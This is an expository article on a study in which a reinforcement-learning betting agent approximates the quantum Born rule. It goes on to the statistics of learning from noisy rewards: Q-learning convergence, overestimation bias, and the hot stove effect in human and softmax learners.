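In classical physics a reference measurement could simply reveal which state the system was already in. Φ would then be the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The weights would equal p(i), and the law of total probability would hold for Experiment 1 as well. Quantum mechanics allows no such measurement. The closest Φ can come to the identity is a matrix with 5/2 on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, and it does so when the reference measurement is a SIC (short for "symmetric informationally complete"), whose four reference states all differ from each other by the same amount. The weight for outcome i is then

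(5/2)p(i) − (1/2)[1 − p(i)] = 3p(i) − 1/2.

A horizontally polarised photon that goes to the beam splitter is certain to leave by the horizontal exit. For the SIC that Piera and colleagues propose to use with real photons, the two calculations work out as follows.

| Reference outcome | p(i) | r(horizontal \| i) | Classical weight | Quantum weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.789 | 0.394 | 0.683 |
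| 2 | 0.394 | 0.789 | 0.394 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.106 | 0.211 | 0.106 | −0.183 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 0.211 | 0.106 | −0.183 |
| Resulting q(horizontal) | | | 0.667 | 1.000 |

The classical answer of two thirds is correct if somebody makes the reference measurement and sends on a photon in the matching reference state, but it is wrong if nobody intercepts the photon. Two of the quantum weights are negative, so they can't be probabilities of anything the photon was doing unobserved.

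Piera and colleagues list three assumptions behind the form q = r·Φ·p: a reference measurement exists, the agent assigns p and r independently, and an outcome gets the same probability whichever measurement it belongs to. Classical physics satisfies them too. *Redesigning quantum theory* (Weiss, 2026) shows that even the simple pattern of the quantum weights, a multiple of p(i) minus a constant, is common among conceivable physical theories. So a good fit between an agent's bets and some matrix does not by itself show that the agent follows the Born rule, because the matrix must also have the entries that quantum theory specifies.

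### How the agent learns to bet

Each learning episode concerns one outcome of one experiment, such as whether a horizontally polarised photon triggers the first of the four reference detectors. On each step the agent chooses one of 51 possible bets, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. Its return is the negative of the quadratic penalty.

The agent is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.5, so half of its bets are random. After 300,000 steps it settles on the bet with the highest average return, and Piera and colleagues interpret that bet as the agent's probability for the outcome. The agent needs a limited set of bets, here a grid of 51, because if it could choose any number between 0 and 1, it would hardly ever repeat a bet and so would never build up a record for any of them.

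Anyone repeating the study needs to correct a missing minus sign. The paper gives the expected reward as p(1 − B)² + (1 − p)B², which is the expected quadratic penalty, and describes the agent as trying to maximise it. An agent that did so would bet 1 on an outcome with a probability of 0.22. This is presumably a slip in the presentation, because the paper's definition of the return on a single step has the correct sign.

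The other detail could affect the results. In the text, the agent favours the bet with the highest average return, but the formula compares running totals. Since no return is positive, a bet's total tends to fall each time the agent makes it. A bet that has averaged −0.17 over 100 tries has a total of −17, so an agent comparing totals would instead choose a bet that has averaged −0.5 over ten tries, for a total of −5. Such an agent would tend to choose the bets it had tried least.

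Piera and colleagues chose the settings in a trial where the outcome had probability 0.22. They generated 50 datasets, trained 50 agents on each, and averaged the final bets for many combinations of ε, grid size and number of steps. Beyond 10,000 steps the average error hardly depended on ε, so they arbitrarily set ε to 0.5. However, errors in opposite directions cancel, so two agents that settle on 0.12 and 0.32 have an average error of zero. The trial shows that ε does not push the bets up or down, but ε could still affect how widely they scatter, and the scatter is what limits the agent later on.

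With the settings fixed, they trained the agent on 200 more datasets for the same outcome. The final bets centred on 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02, or one step of the grid. In another test, with 200 randomly chosen probabilities, the squared error fell steadily as the number of steps grew.

The agent learns each bet separately, and nothing in the algorithm makes its bets on rival outcomes add up to 1. If the two exits of a beam splitter have probabilities 0.22 and 0.78, errors of ordinary size could leave the agent with bets of 0.24 and 0.80, which add up to 1.04. So the agent can remain slightly incoherent even by the ordinary rules of probability, which don't depend on the Born rule.

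### From bets to a matrix

The Born rule connects several probabilities, so Piera and colleagues needed many bets to test it. They drew 30 quantum states at random and paired each with three standard measurements. For a photon, these measurements distinguish horizontal from vertical polarisation, one diagonal polarisation from the other, and left from right circular polarisation. Each of the 90 pairs is an "experimental episode" and requires 14 learning episodes: two for the outcomes of Experiment 1, four for Experiment 2, and eight for Experiment 3, which has two outcomes for each of four reference states.

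A full run therefore contains 1,260 learning episodes. If each has its own data, the run uses 378 million simulated outcomes. According to the paper's introduction, coming reasonably close to the Born rule takes on the order of 100,000 outcomes, but that figure is for a single bet.

Each experimental episode gives two equations of the form q = r·Φ·p, one for each outcome, so a run has 180 equations for the 16 unknown entries of Φ. Because the bets contain errors, no matrix satisfies all the equations exactly. The fitting procedure picks the matrix that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the two sides of each equation.

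For the horizontal photon, the grid bets nearest to the true probabilities are 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10 in Experiment 2; 0.78, 0.78, 0.22 and 0.22 in Experiment 3; and 1 in Experiment 1. The quantum matrix predicts 1.004 for the Experiment 1 bet from the other eight, a squared difference of about 0.00002. The identity matrix predicts 0.668, a squared difference of 0.11, so fitting to bets like these strongly favours the quantum matrix.

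To measure how far a fitted matrix is from the ideal one, Piera and colleagues take the difference between each pair of corresponding entries, square it, add up all 16 squares and take the square root. Two other matrices give a sense of scale. The identity matrix differs from the ideal one by 3/2 in the four diagonal entries and by 1/2 in the other twelve, so its distance is

√(4 × 9/4 + 12 × 1/4) = √12 ≈ 3.46.

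A matrix with 1/4 in every entry is uninformative, because it predicts the same q for every state. It differs by 9/4 on the diagonal and by 3/4 elsewhere, which gives

√(4 × 81/16 + 12 × 9/16) = √27 ≈ 5.20.

The agent's bets were much closer to the quantum pattern than to the classical one. Over 200 runs, the matrices fitted to its bets had a mean distance of 0.52 from the ideal matrix, with a standard deviation of 0.14. This mean is 15% of the classical matrix's distance from the ideal. If the error were spread evenly over the 16 entries, each would be off by about 0.13, where the correct values are 2.5 and −0.5.

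Piera and colleagues add that the deviation from zero "remains significant". But a distance can't be negative, so random errors produce a positive mean even if they cancel out across runs. A mean of 0.52 is compatible with both pure noise and a lasting bias in the agent. To tell them apart, a tester could average the 200 fitted matrices entry by entry, which would remove most of the noise but keep any bias, and then measure the distance of the average. A small part of any remaining distance could still come from the fit, because least-squares fits tend to shrink their coefficients when the inputs (here p and r) contain errors.

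The distance measures consistency among bets more than accuracy. Suppose an agent mistook every horizontal photon for a vertical one. It would bet 0 on the horizontal exit, and its bets in Experiment 2 would be 0.106, 0.106, 0.394 and 0.394. These bets satisfy the Born rule because they are the right ones for a vertical photon. The agent would therefore add nothing to the distance, even though it would receive the maximum penalty on every bet in Experiment 1. This fits the QBist view that the rule concerns how an agent's beliefs fit together, but a tester who also wants to know whether the bets are accurate has to compare them with the true probabilities.

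The agent plays no part in fitting the matrix. It never compares its bets across experiments and would not detect inconsistencies between them. DeBrota, Fuchs and Schack distinguish agents in general from "users" of quantum mechanics, who can apply the theory as a norm. By that definition, this agent is not a user. Piera and colleagues make the same point when they describe the matrix as a summary of the agent's behaviour, not its output. The bets approach the Born rule because the simulated frequencies obey it. If the data had come from a classical system, the same algorithm would have produced a matrix close to the identity.

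### What keeps the agent from the exact rule

Piera and colleagues attribute the remaining distance mainly to limited data and to the grid of bets. To check this, they repeated the procedure without the agent. They started from the true probabilities, added random errors from a bell curve of adjustable width, rounded the results to a grid, and fitted Φ as before. With each of three grid sizes, the mean distance approached zero and the runs differed less from each other as the curve narrowed.

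The check shows that the fitting procedure recovers the right matrix from accurate bets. Because the artificial errors were centred on the truth by design, it can't show whether the agent's own bets become accurate. For example, it doesn't cover an agent that always settles 0.05 too high. The evidence against such a bias comes from separate tests on single probabilities, where the bets centred on the true value and their scatter kept shrinking with more steps.

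At 300,000 steps, limited data caused much more error than the grid did. The grid can put a bet at most 0.01 away from the true probability. If the true values fall evenly between grid points, the typical rounding error is 0.02/√12, or about 0.006. The scatter of 0.02 comes from a test with a probability of 0.22, which is exactly 11/50 and so involves no rounding. Rounding therefore accounts for about 8% of the squared error of a typical bet, and would become the main source of error only if the scatter fell below about 0.006. A finer grid would reduce the rounding error but leave the agent with less experience of each bet.

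A third condition, the choice of reward, matters more than either of these, and it is easy to overlook because the study never varies it. Piera and colleagues acknowledge that by choosing the quadratic score they "effectively guaranteed" that the bets would track long-run frequencies. With the absolute penalty, an agent does best by betting 0 on any outcome with a probability below one half. No SIC outcome has a probability above one half, and an outcome reaches one half only when the photon is already in the matching reference state. The agent would therefore bet 0 on all four reference outcomes for practically every state. Every entry of p would then be 0, r·Φ·p would be 0 whatever Φ was, and no matrix could account for the bets in Experiment 1, however much data there was. So the simulation shows that an agent with a suitable reward can approach the Born rule, but leaves open whether agents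 with other rewards would.

### The proposed experiment with real photons

The outcomes in the study were all simulated under ideal conditions, but Piera and colleagues also designed an experiment to produce real ones. A crystal emits photons in pairs, so detecting one photon shows that the other is present. Wave plates set the second photon's polarisation. The photon then goes to a beam splitter with two detectors for Experiments 1 and 3, or to an interferometer with four exits, one for each outcome of the SIC, for Experiment 2. The agent would learn from the detector clicks as it learned from the simulated data.

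The planned states and measurements can tolerate some noise. Piera and colleagues calculate that, on a scale from 0 (no noise) to 1 (complete noise), a classical explanation of the results would become possible only at about 0.41 for noise that randomises the polarisation entirely, and at about 0.37 for noise that destroys only part of the information.

Piera and colleagues published the study in *Physical Review Research* in July 2025. Nobody appears to have published results from running the experiment, although the necessary equipment is obtainable. *Experimental realization and self-testing of semisymmetric informationally complete measurements* (2026) describes four-outcome measurements on photons that are closely related to the SIC. In three versions of the device, a test quantity was within 1% of the theoretical prediction, and the remaining differences came mainly from imperfect wave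 plates and random variation in photon counts.

Later related work went in other directions. Weiss, one of the co-authors, developed the theory of Φ, which he calls the "Born matrix", without a learning agent. *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026) includes a betting agent built as a quantum circuit. The agent starts with a stake of 1/4 on the outcome of a second measurement and can raise it to 3/4, depending on the result of the first. The Born rule also gives that outcome a probability of 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first result. The circuit is designed to set the stake according to that result, so the agent has nothing to learn from its winnings.

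Physicists can test whether photons obey quantum mechanics without a learning agent. In *Experimentally bounding deviations from quantum theory* (2017), Mazurek, Pusey and colleagues worked directly from measured frequencies, without assuming the quantum formalism. They found the smallest and largest sets of possible states consistent with their data. The smaller set had 97.7% of the volume of the larger, which leaves little room for deviations. In *Experimentally bounding deviations from quantum theory for a photonic three-level system* (2021), Grabowecky and colleagues extended the method to a photon shared among three paths. They found that the space of states most likely had nine dimensions, as quantum theory predicts. *Theory-agnostic nonclassicality certification in an integrated photonic circuit* (2026) applies the approach on an optical chip.

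Direct methods like these would be a useful control if someone ran the betting experiment with real photons. In the simulation, any distance from the ideal matrix comes from the agent or from the fit. In the experiment, a reference measurement that is not quite a SIC would also produce a distance, even for a perfect bettor. A tester could fit one matrix to the photon frequencies and another to the agent's bets on the same photons. The difference between the two matrices would measure the agent's contribution.

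### Would organisms learn the rule?

Piera and colleagues tentatively infer that organisms would be unlikely to develop behaviour sensitive to quantum effects, "except perhaps in highly contrived situations". Their agent needed a very large number of trials even though it had one task, a reward that depended only on accurate prediction, and clean data from the simplest quantum system, whereas organisms face noise and have to survive while they learn. The researchers also cite simulations by the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and collaborators, in which organisms that perceived only what affected their survival outcompeted organisms that perceived everything in their environment.

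The conclusion may be right, but the simulation gives it little support. The agent's difficulty has almost nothing to do with quantum mechanics. In each learning episode it estimates how often one thing happens, and it would need just as many trials to learn that a bent coin lands heads 22% of the time. Quantum mechanics matters only when the tester combines the bets, and even then the ideal matrix at most doubles the effect of an error in a single bet from Experiment 2.

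An organism could also benefit from a quantum effect without reproducing the whole matrix. It would only have to learn the probabilities that affect its own choices, and some of these are far from their classical values. For the horizontal photon, the quantum probability is 1 and the classical probability is two thirds, a difference that a few dozen trials would normally reveal.

Piera and colleagues allow that an agent with a different structure, especially one shaped by evolution, might do better, but a much simpler change would also help greatly. An observer who only counted how often the outcome occurred could estimate a probability of 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.02 after about 430 trials. The agent took 300,000 trials, largely because it judges each of its 51 bets only by the returns from the trials on which it made that bet.

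## Errors from limited data and noisy returns

### Why nearby bets are hard to tell apart

Because the quadratic penalty is flat near its minimum, an agent that learns from it has to detect very small differences in averages despite large random variation. The event of probability 0.22 that Piera and colleagues used to tune their betting agent shows roughly how much data this takes. They do not make the calculation below, but it needs only their quadratic penalty and their grid of 51 bets.

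Suppose an event has probability 0.22. An agent that bets 0.22 receives a penalty of 0.78² = 0.6084 if the event happens and 0.22² = 0.0484 if it doesn't. The average penalty is 0.1716, and the standard deviation is (0.6084 − 0.0484) × √(0.22 × 0.78), or about 0.232. Moving the bet by one grid step, to 0.20 or 0.24, raises the average penalty by 0.02² = 0.0004. The standard deviation on a single trial is therefore about 580 times as large as the difference the agent has to detect.

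Averaging over n trials reduces the standard deviation to 0.232/√n. For the difference between the averages of two neighbouring bets it is about √2 times that, and it falls to 0.0004 when

n = 2 × (0.232/0.0004)² ≈ 670,000.

Even after 670,000 trials of each bet, the better one has the lower average penalty only 84% of the time.

More distant bets take far fewer trials to rule out, because the extra penalty grows with the square of the distance. By the same standard, ruling out a bet two grid steps away takes about 42,000 trials of each, and a bet five steps away about 1,100. With only 300,000 trials across all its bets, the agent had enough data to reject the distant ones but not to choose reliably between neighbours, which is why it finished with a typical error of one grid step.

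The same reasoning gives a general rate. A bet at distance d from the best one costs d² extra, and the agent can't detect this cost while it is smaller than the noise in the averages, which is some constant c divided by √n. Setting d² = c/√n gives

d = √c × n^(−1/4).

Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many trials, and reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many. On a fixed grid of bets, this rate holds only while the typical error is larger than a grid step. Once the error is smaller than that, the agent picks the nearest available bet more and more reliably, until only the rounding error remains. Piera and colleagues measured how the spread shrank with the number of training steps using a probability of 0.23, which lies midway between two bets on the 0.02 grid, so the agent's bets could never come closer to it than 0.01.

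For an observer who counts outcomes, the standard deviation of the observed frequency is √(0.22 × 0.78/n). This error shrinks as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes only four times as many trials. The observer needs about 430 trials to reach an error of 0.02 and about 1,700 to reach 0.01. Reaching 0.01 by comparing averages of separate bets takes nearly 11 million trials of each bet.

The agent's own trials contain almost all the information the observer uses. A penalty of 0.6084 on a bet of 0.22 shows that the event happened, and only a bet of 0.5, where the penalty is 0.25 either way, shows nothing about the outcome. But the agent judges each bet only by the trials in which it made that bet. If it scored bets of 0.22 and 0.24 against every outcome, chance would affect both scores almost equally, and about 1,700 shared trials would distinguish the bets as well as 670,000 trials of each do now.

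### When value estimates converge

In many tasks a choice also changes the situation the agent faces next. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, extends the basic update to such tasks. The agent keeps a value estimate for each action in each situation, and after each action it moves the estimate part of the way towards

return + γ × (highest value estimate in the next situation).

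The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count.

Mathematicians have proved that these estimates eventually reach the correct values under certain conditions. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning* (2010), states them for a variant of the method:

- the numbers of situations and actions are finite, and the agent stores a separate estimate for each pair;
- γ is below 1, and the returns have finite variance;
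- the agent tries every action in every situation without end;
- for each pair, the learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum.

The condition on the sum of the learning rates ensures that the agent can recover from a bad starting estimate. If the rates are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, they add up to only about 0.64, and the weight on the starting estimate never falls below (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. For a machine that pays 0.8 on average, an estimate that starts at 0 will then approach only 0.4 on average. The condition on the squares limits how much noise later returns can add. A learning rate of 1/n meets both conditions.

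### A learning rate that stays constant

A constant learning rate breaks the condition on the squares, which is why the estimate never quite settles. In a bandit problem, the size of the resulting fluctuation is easy to derive. Each update multiplies the old estimate by 1 − α and adds α times a new return. If returns have variance σ² and the variance of the estimate has settled at v, then

v = (1 − α)²v + α²σ², which gives v = σ²α/(2 − α).

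If an agent estimates how often the event of probability 0.22 happens, with α = 0.1, then σ² = 0.1716 and v is about 0.009. The standard deviation of its estimate therefore stays at about 0.095, even after a million trials. A plain average of 19 trials would be equally noisy, because (2 − α)/α = 19.

A smaller α reduces the fluctuation but slows learning. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 requires an α of about 0.0047. The influence of the starting estimate then takes about 490 trials to fall to a tenth of its initial size, compared with 22 when α = 0.1.

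The fluctuation does much more damage to an agent that chooses among bets, because the penalty differs little between them. With α = 0.1, the agent's estimate of the penalty for betting 0.22 would fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.053. The average penalty for betting 0.40 is only 0.032 higher, so the agent would keep switching between bets that far apart.

In a bandit problem these fluctuations centre on the true value, so a tester can remove most of them by averaging the estimates over time. In Q-learning the average estimate is itself wrong, and this bias lasts as long as α stays fixed. *Constant Stepsize Q-learning* (2024) shows that averaging does not eliminate the bias and that, under the paper's assumptions, it is proportional to α when α is small. *Prelimit Coupling and Steady-State Convergence of Constant-stepsize Nonsmooth Contractive SA* (2024) finds that the bias is in general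 of order √α, so dividing α by four only halves it. The bias shrinks much faster if the task has a unique best policy and the noise is well behaved. The general result is worse because Q-learning takes the highest of several estimates, and when two actions are equally good, even small fluctuations change which one is highest.

### Why the best-looking option looks too good

Taking the highest of several noisy estimates creates an upward bias, even if each estimate is correct on average. Suppose two machines each pay 1 on half of all plays and 0 on the rest, and an agent plays each one once. At least one machine pays with probability 3/4, so the higher estimate averages 0.75, although each machine's true average is 0.5. With ten such machines, the highest estimate would be 1 in all but about one case in a thousand.

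Van Hasselt's remedy, the double estimator, splits the data in half. The agent uses one half to choose the option that looks best and the other to estimate its value, so luck that made an option look good in the first half doesn't raise its estimate. The following averages are for an agent that plays each of two machines twice. The double estimator uses the first play of each machine to choose one, breaking ties at random, and its second play to estimate its value.

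| Payout rates | True value of the better machine | Highest average | Double estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.68 |

The double estimator is unbiased when the machines are equal, because either choice has the same expected value. When they differ, it sometimes picks the worse machine and correctly gives it a low value, which pulls the average down. For machines paying 20% and 80%, its bias is −0.12, about eight times as large as the bias it was meant to correct. Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the original estimator never underestimates on average and the double estimator never overestimates. The paper also cites earlier proofs that, for many common distributions, no method is unbiased in every case. Which method is better depends on how far apart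 the options' values are, which the agent doesn't know.

The same bias affects anyone who tests several versions of an agent and reports the best score. In an example by Varma and Simon that van Hasselt discusses, a classifier had a true error rate of 50%. Choosing the settings with the lowest measured error gave an estimate of 41.7%, while a method that chose the settings and measured the error separately gave 54.2%.

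The upward bias shrinks slowly as data accumulate. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on this bias for actions with equal average returns and normally distributed noise. With ten such actions, a standard deviation of 1 and 100 tries of each action, the highest estimate is too high by at least 0.10 on average, ignoring discounting. Lowering this limit to 0.01 takes 10,000 tries of each action.

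Döring and colleagues point out that overestimating every option equally would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. Mistakes arise when some options are noisier than others. Suppose one door leads to a sure payoff of 0.02 and another to a choice of ten gambles, each with an average payoff of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. After 100 tries of each gamble, the highest observed average will be about +0.05, so the agent will tend to choose the wrong door.

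Q-learning also uses the inflated value to update other estimates. Van Hasselt simulated a roulette player who can make any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away. Almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average and walking away yields $0, so the player should leave. With γ = 0.95, α = 1/n and an update for every action on every trial, Q-learning still valued all the bets between $22.63 and $22.67 after 100,000 trials. Early wins on a few bets had raised the highest estimate, which the agent then used to update all the others.

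The estimates take so long to come down because of the learning rate. If the estimates for all the bets are too high by the same amount e, their targets are too high by 0.95e. An update with α = 1/n then removes only a fraction 0.05/n of the error, so the error shrinks roughly as n^(−0.05). Halving it takes about 2²⁰, or a million, times as many trials. Van Hasselt also tried a learning rate of 1/n^0.8, which shrinks more slowly, and the bets still had values between $9.58 and $9.64 after 100,000 trials. Both learning rates meet the conditions for convergence.

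Double Q-learning applies the double estimator by keeping two sets of value estimates, and it approached the correct values much faster in this game. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), it also converges under the same standard conditions as Q-learning, but Double DQN, the widely used version for neural networks, removes only part of the bias. Döring and colleagues warn that double Q-learning sometimes severely underestimates values. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) describes other remedies, which average several sets of estimates or use the lowest of them.

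### How fast Q-learning can be

Recent theory gives much more informative answers than a guarantee of eventual convergence. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, consider a task with S situations and A actions in which the agent can sample every pair equally often. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of samples that is enough to bring every value estimate within ε of the truth is

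SA / [(1 − γ)⁴ε²].

Halving the error takes four times as many samples, as it does for the observer who counts outcomes. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95, which gives later payoffs more weight, multiplies the number of samples needed by 16.

This result requires a learning rate α that suits γ, such as α = 1/[1 + c(1 − γ)n], where c is a constant. In the roulette game, with c = 1 and ignoring noise, an error shared by all the bets would fall to about 1/5,000 of its starting size after 100,000 trials. With α = 1/n, more than half of it would remain. So when an agent is stuck at absurd values, the cause may be a poor choice of learning rate rather than a lack of data.

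Plain Q-learning is still slower than it needs to be. Chen and colleagues describe a task with only four situations and two actions in which the number of samples it needs grows with γ as quickly as the formula suggests. Methods that first estimate the environment's probabilities and then plan need 1/(1 − γ) times fewer samples, or 20 times fewer when γ = 0.95. When each situation has only one action, the corresponding update matches the best possible rate, which suggests that Q-learning is slower because it chooses the highest estimate. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a version of Q-learning with an added step to reduce noise also reaches the best possible rate.

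An agent that learns from its own stream of experience can't sample every pair equally. Chen and colleagues show that for a fixed way of choosing actions, 1/μ then replaces SA in the formula, where μ is the long-run share of trials spent on the least-tried pair. If an agent has two actions in a single situation and tries one of them on 5% of trials, 1/μ is 20 while SA is 2, so learning both values to the same accuracy takes ten times as long. The agent also needs some extra trials at the start, and their number hardly depends on ε.

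Most agents also change how they choose as they learn. In *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026) give the first upper limit on regret for plain Q-learning of this kind. With a form of epsilon-greedy exploration that fades over time, regret after N steps grows no faster than about N^(9/10). Methods that favour uncertain actions achieve √N. Halving the limit on average regret per step takes about 1,000 times as many steps under the N^(9/10) limit, compared with four times as many under √N.

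A weak guarantee may reflect only the difficulty of the proof, not a slow algorithm. For one version of Q-learning that maximises the average return per step, earlier work guaranteed only that an error measure falls at a rate close to n^(−1/10). *O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) proves a rate of n^(−1/2) for the same algorithm. For another version, *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (2026) guarantees an error of ε with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε³, which is more than the best possible 1/ε².

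Noise causes much of this slowness. When an agent knows the environment's payoffs and probabilities, it can calculate the values by sweeping repeatedly over all situations, and each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, 14 sweeps at least halve the error, however small it already is. An agent that learns from samples needs more data for each halving than for the one before. These guarantees also assume that the agent stores a separate estimate for every pair, and Rawat notes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside such settings.

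### Rare payoffs and variable payoffs

Noise is most harmful when much of an option's value comes from a rare payoff. Suppose an option yields 1,000 on one trial in a thousand and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1. An agent that tries it 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the payoff, in which case it will estimate the option's value as exactly 0. Because every return it has seen is 0, the agent cannot tell from them that the estimate is unreliable.

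To test how people handle such options, Barron and Erev (2003) asked participants to choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times, showing them only the payoff of the button they clicked. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, repeated the experiment with 42 students in Japan. The table shows how often participants chose the option with the higher average. It also shows how many times each variable option must be tried before one standard error shrinks to the difference between the true averages.

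| Better option | Worse option | Trials needed | Chose better option: Barron and Erev | Chose better option: Fujikawa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 with probability 0.8 | 3 for certain | 64 | 63% | 48% |
| 4 with probability 0.2 | 3 with probability 0.25 | about 1,700 | 51% | 55% |
| 32 with probability 0.1 | 3 for certain | about 2,300 | 28% | 22% |

Most people avoided the option that sometimes paid 32, although it averaged 3.2 against a sure 3. Limited data can explain part of this, since even a participant who clicked that button on all 400 rounds and remembered every payoff would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing an average below 3. Limited data can't explain the choices between a likely 4 and a sure 3, where 400 rounds gave ample evidence. Erev and Barron propose that people rely on small samples of their past experience, which usually leave out rare outcomes.

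Barron and Erev's results also show choices moving towards chance as payoffs become more variable, which Erev and Barron call the payoff variability effect. When both probabilities in the first pair were divided by about four, which made the worse option uncertain too, people chose the better option 51% of the time, down from 63%. But the change also cut the difference between the average payoffs from 0.2 to 0.05, which gave people less reason to prefer either button, so the comparison does not show the effect of variability alone.

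In Fujikawa's replication, individual students' choices moved towards chance with the more variable pair. The average, which rose from 48% to 55%, didn't show this because strong preferences in opposite directions had cancelled out. With the likely 4 and the sure 3, only 4 of the 42 students chose the better button on between 44.5% and 55.5% of rounds, while eight chose it on less than 4% and three on more than 97%. With the more variable pair, 17 students fell within the band around 50%. Every student saw the pairs in the same order, however, so practice or fatigue may have contributed. Fujikawa attributes much of the avoidance of the better button to students who gave it up after it had paid them nothing.

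## How avoiding options that disappointed biases what is learned

People who overrate a button keep clicking it and soon discover their mistake, but people who give up on a button after it pays nothing never see the later payoffs that might have corrected their bad impression. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, even a cold one. They argued that it biases learners against risky and unfamiliar options, even learners who don't dislike risk or novelty.

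### Unequal samples and biased averages

The bias appears even if the learner merely tries a disappointing option less instead of abandoning it, as *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) showed. In the paper's example, an option's payoffs follow a bell curve with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive and one more if it is not. Its estimate is the plain average of all the payoffs it has drawn.

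The first two draws have a positive average half the time, and in those cases the average is 0.564 in expectation. In the other half it is −0.564. All later draws average 0. After a good start, the first two draws are 2 of 12 observations, so the expected final average is 0.564 × 2/12 = 0.094. After a bad start they are 2 of 3, and it is −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376. The two cases are equally likely, so the overall expectation is

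(0.094 − 0.376)/2 = −0.141.

Denrell reports that 58.7% of the final averages are negative (the exact figure is 58.5%). About 37% of the averages that start positive end negative, while only 20% of those that start negative end positive. The bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, and is −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5.

Denrell proves that the bias exists for any payoff distribution if a better first average always leads to a larger second sample. It also exists if the learner uses a constant learning rate instead of a plain average. If the learner takes more draws after a bad start, the bias is upwards. For example, if a tester gives extra trials only to the agents that did badly at first, the average score across all agents will tend to be too high. With plain averages, the bias fades as both samples grow. With 1,000 further draws after a bad start and 10,000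 after a good one, it would be −0.0005.

This downward bias can coexist with the upward bias that comes from taking the highest of several estimates. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves that, for a broad class of learners that favour options with good records, the expected average reward recorded for any given option is never above its true mean. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that the bias can turn positive if someone stops collecting data when an option looks good, or picks the best-looking option afterwards. To test whether an agent underrates a particular option, a tester should therefore choose the option and when to stop in advance.

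### Bayesian learners

A learner that follows Bayes' rule gives less weight to a small sample, which removes the bias on average. Denrell proves this for a case where the true means of many options follow a bell curve centred on 0, and each learner knows that distribution and samples one option in the way described above. The learners' final beliefs then also average 0. This happens because a Bayesian learner cannot expect its next evidence to move its belief in a particular direction. If it expected that, it would already have changed the belief.

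More than half of these learners nevertheless end up pessimistic. Denrell (2024), in a longer version of *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, simulated options whose true means had a standard deviation of 1. When payoffs also varied around those means with a standard deviation of 1, 53.4% of learners finished with a belief below 0. With much noisier payoffs, 57.7% did. (The paper gives the variance of the noisier payoffs as 5, but 57.7% is the exact result for a standard deviation of 5. A variance of 5 gives 55.9%.) The pessimists have seen few payoffs, so their beliefs stay closer to 0 than those of the optimists, who have seen more. The two groups therefore balance out in the average.

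Denrell describes this as most learners underestimating their option, but he compares their estimates with the average option. In his model, exactly half of Bayesian learners underestimate the option they sampled and half overestimate it, however they decide when to sample. Agents in a test may therefore be following Bayes' rule perfectly even if most of them rate their option below average.

### The long-run choices of a softmax learner

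Constant learning rates make the hot stove effect permanent. Suppose a safe option always pays s, and a risky option's payoffs follow a bell curve with mean s + d and standard deviation σ. The learner uses softmax choice and a constant learning rate α, and already knows what the safe option pays. Its current estimate of the risky option's payoff is m. The long-run chance that the learner picks the risky option follows in four steps.

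1. The learner updates m only when it tries the risky option. Taken once per try, m settles into a bell curve with mean s + d and variance v = σ²α/(2 − α), the usual variance under a constant learning rate.
2. At a given m, the chance of picking the risky option is 1/(1 + exp(−β(m − s))). The learner therefore takes 1 + exp(−β(m − s)) trials, on average, to try it again, and m stays the same until it does. Low estimates last longer than high ones.
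3. Averaging this waiting time over the bell curve of estimates gives 1 + exp(−βd + β²v/2).
4. The share of trials on which the learner picks the risky option is 1 divided by the average waiting time.

Substituting for v gives

P(risky) = 1 / [1 + exp(−βd + β²σ²α/(2(2 − α)))].

With d = 0.5, σ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 4, the exponent is −2 + 2.67 = 0.67, so the learner picks the better, risky option on about 34% of trials. If it knew the true values, the second term would be zero and it would pick that option on 88% of trials.

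The learner favours the safe option whenever the exponent is positive. For d = 0.5 and σ = 1, this means α(1 + β) > 2. In the example above, α(1 + β) is 2.5. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, give the same threshold, taken from a 2007 paper by Denrell, for a safe option that pays 1 and a risky one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold depends on d and σ.

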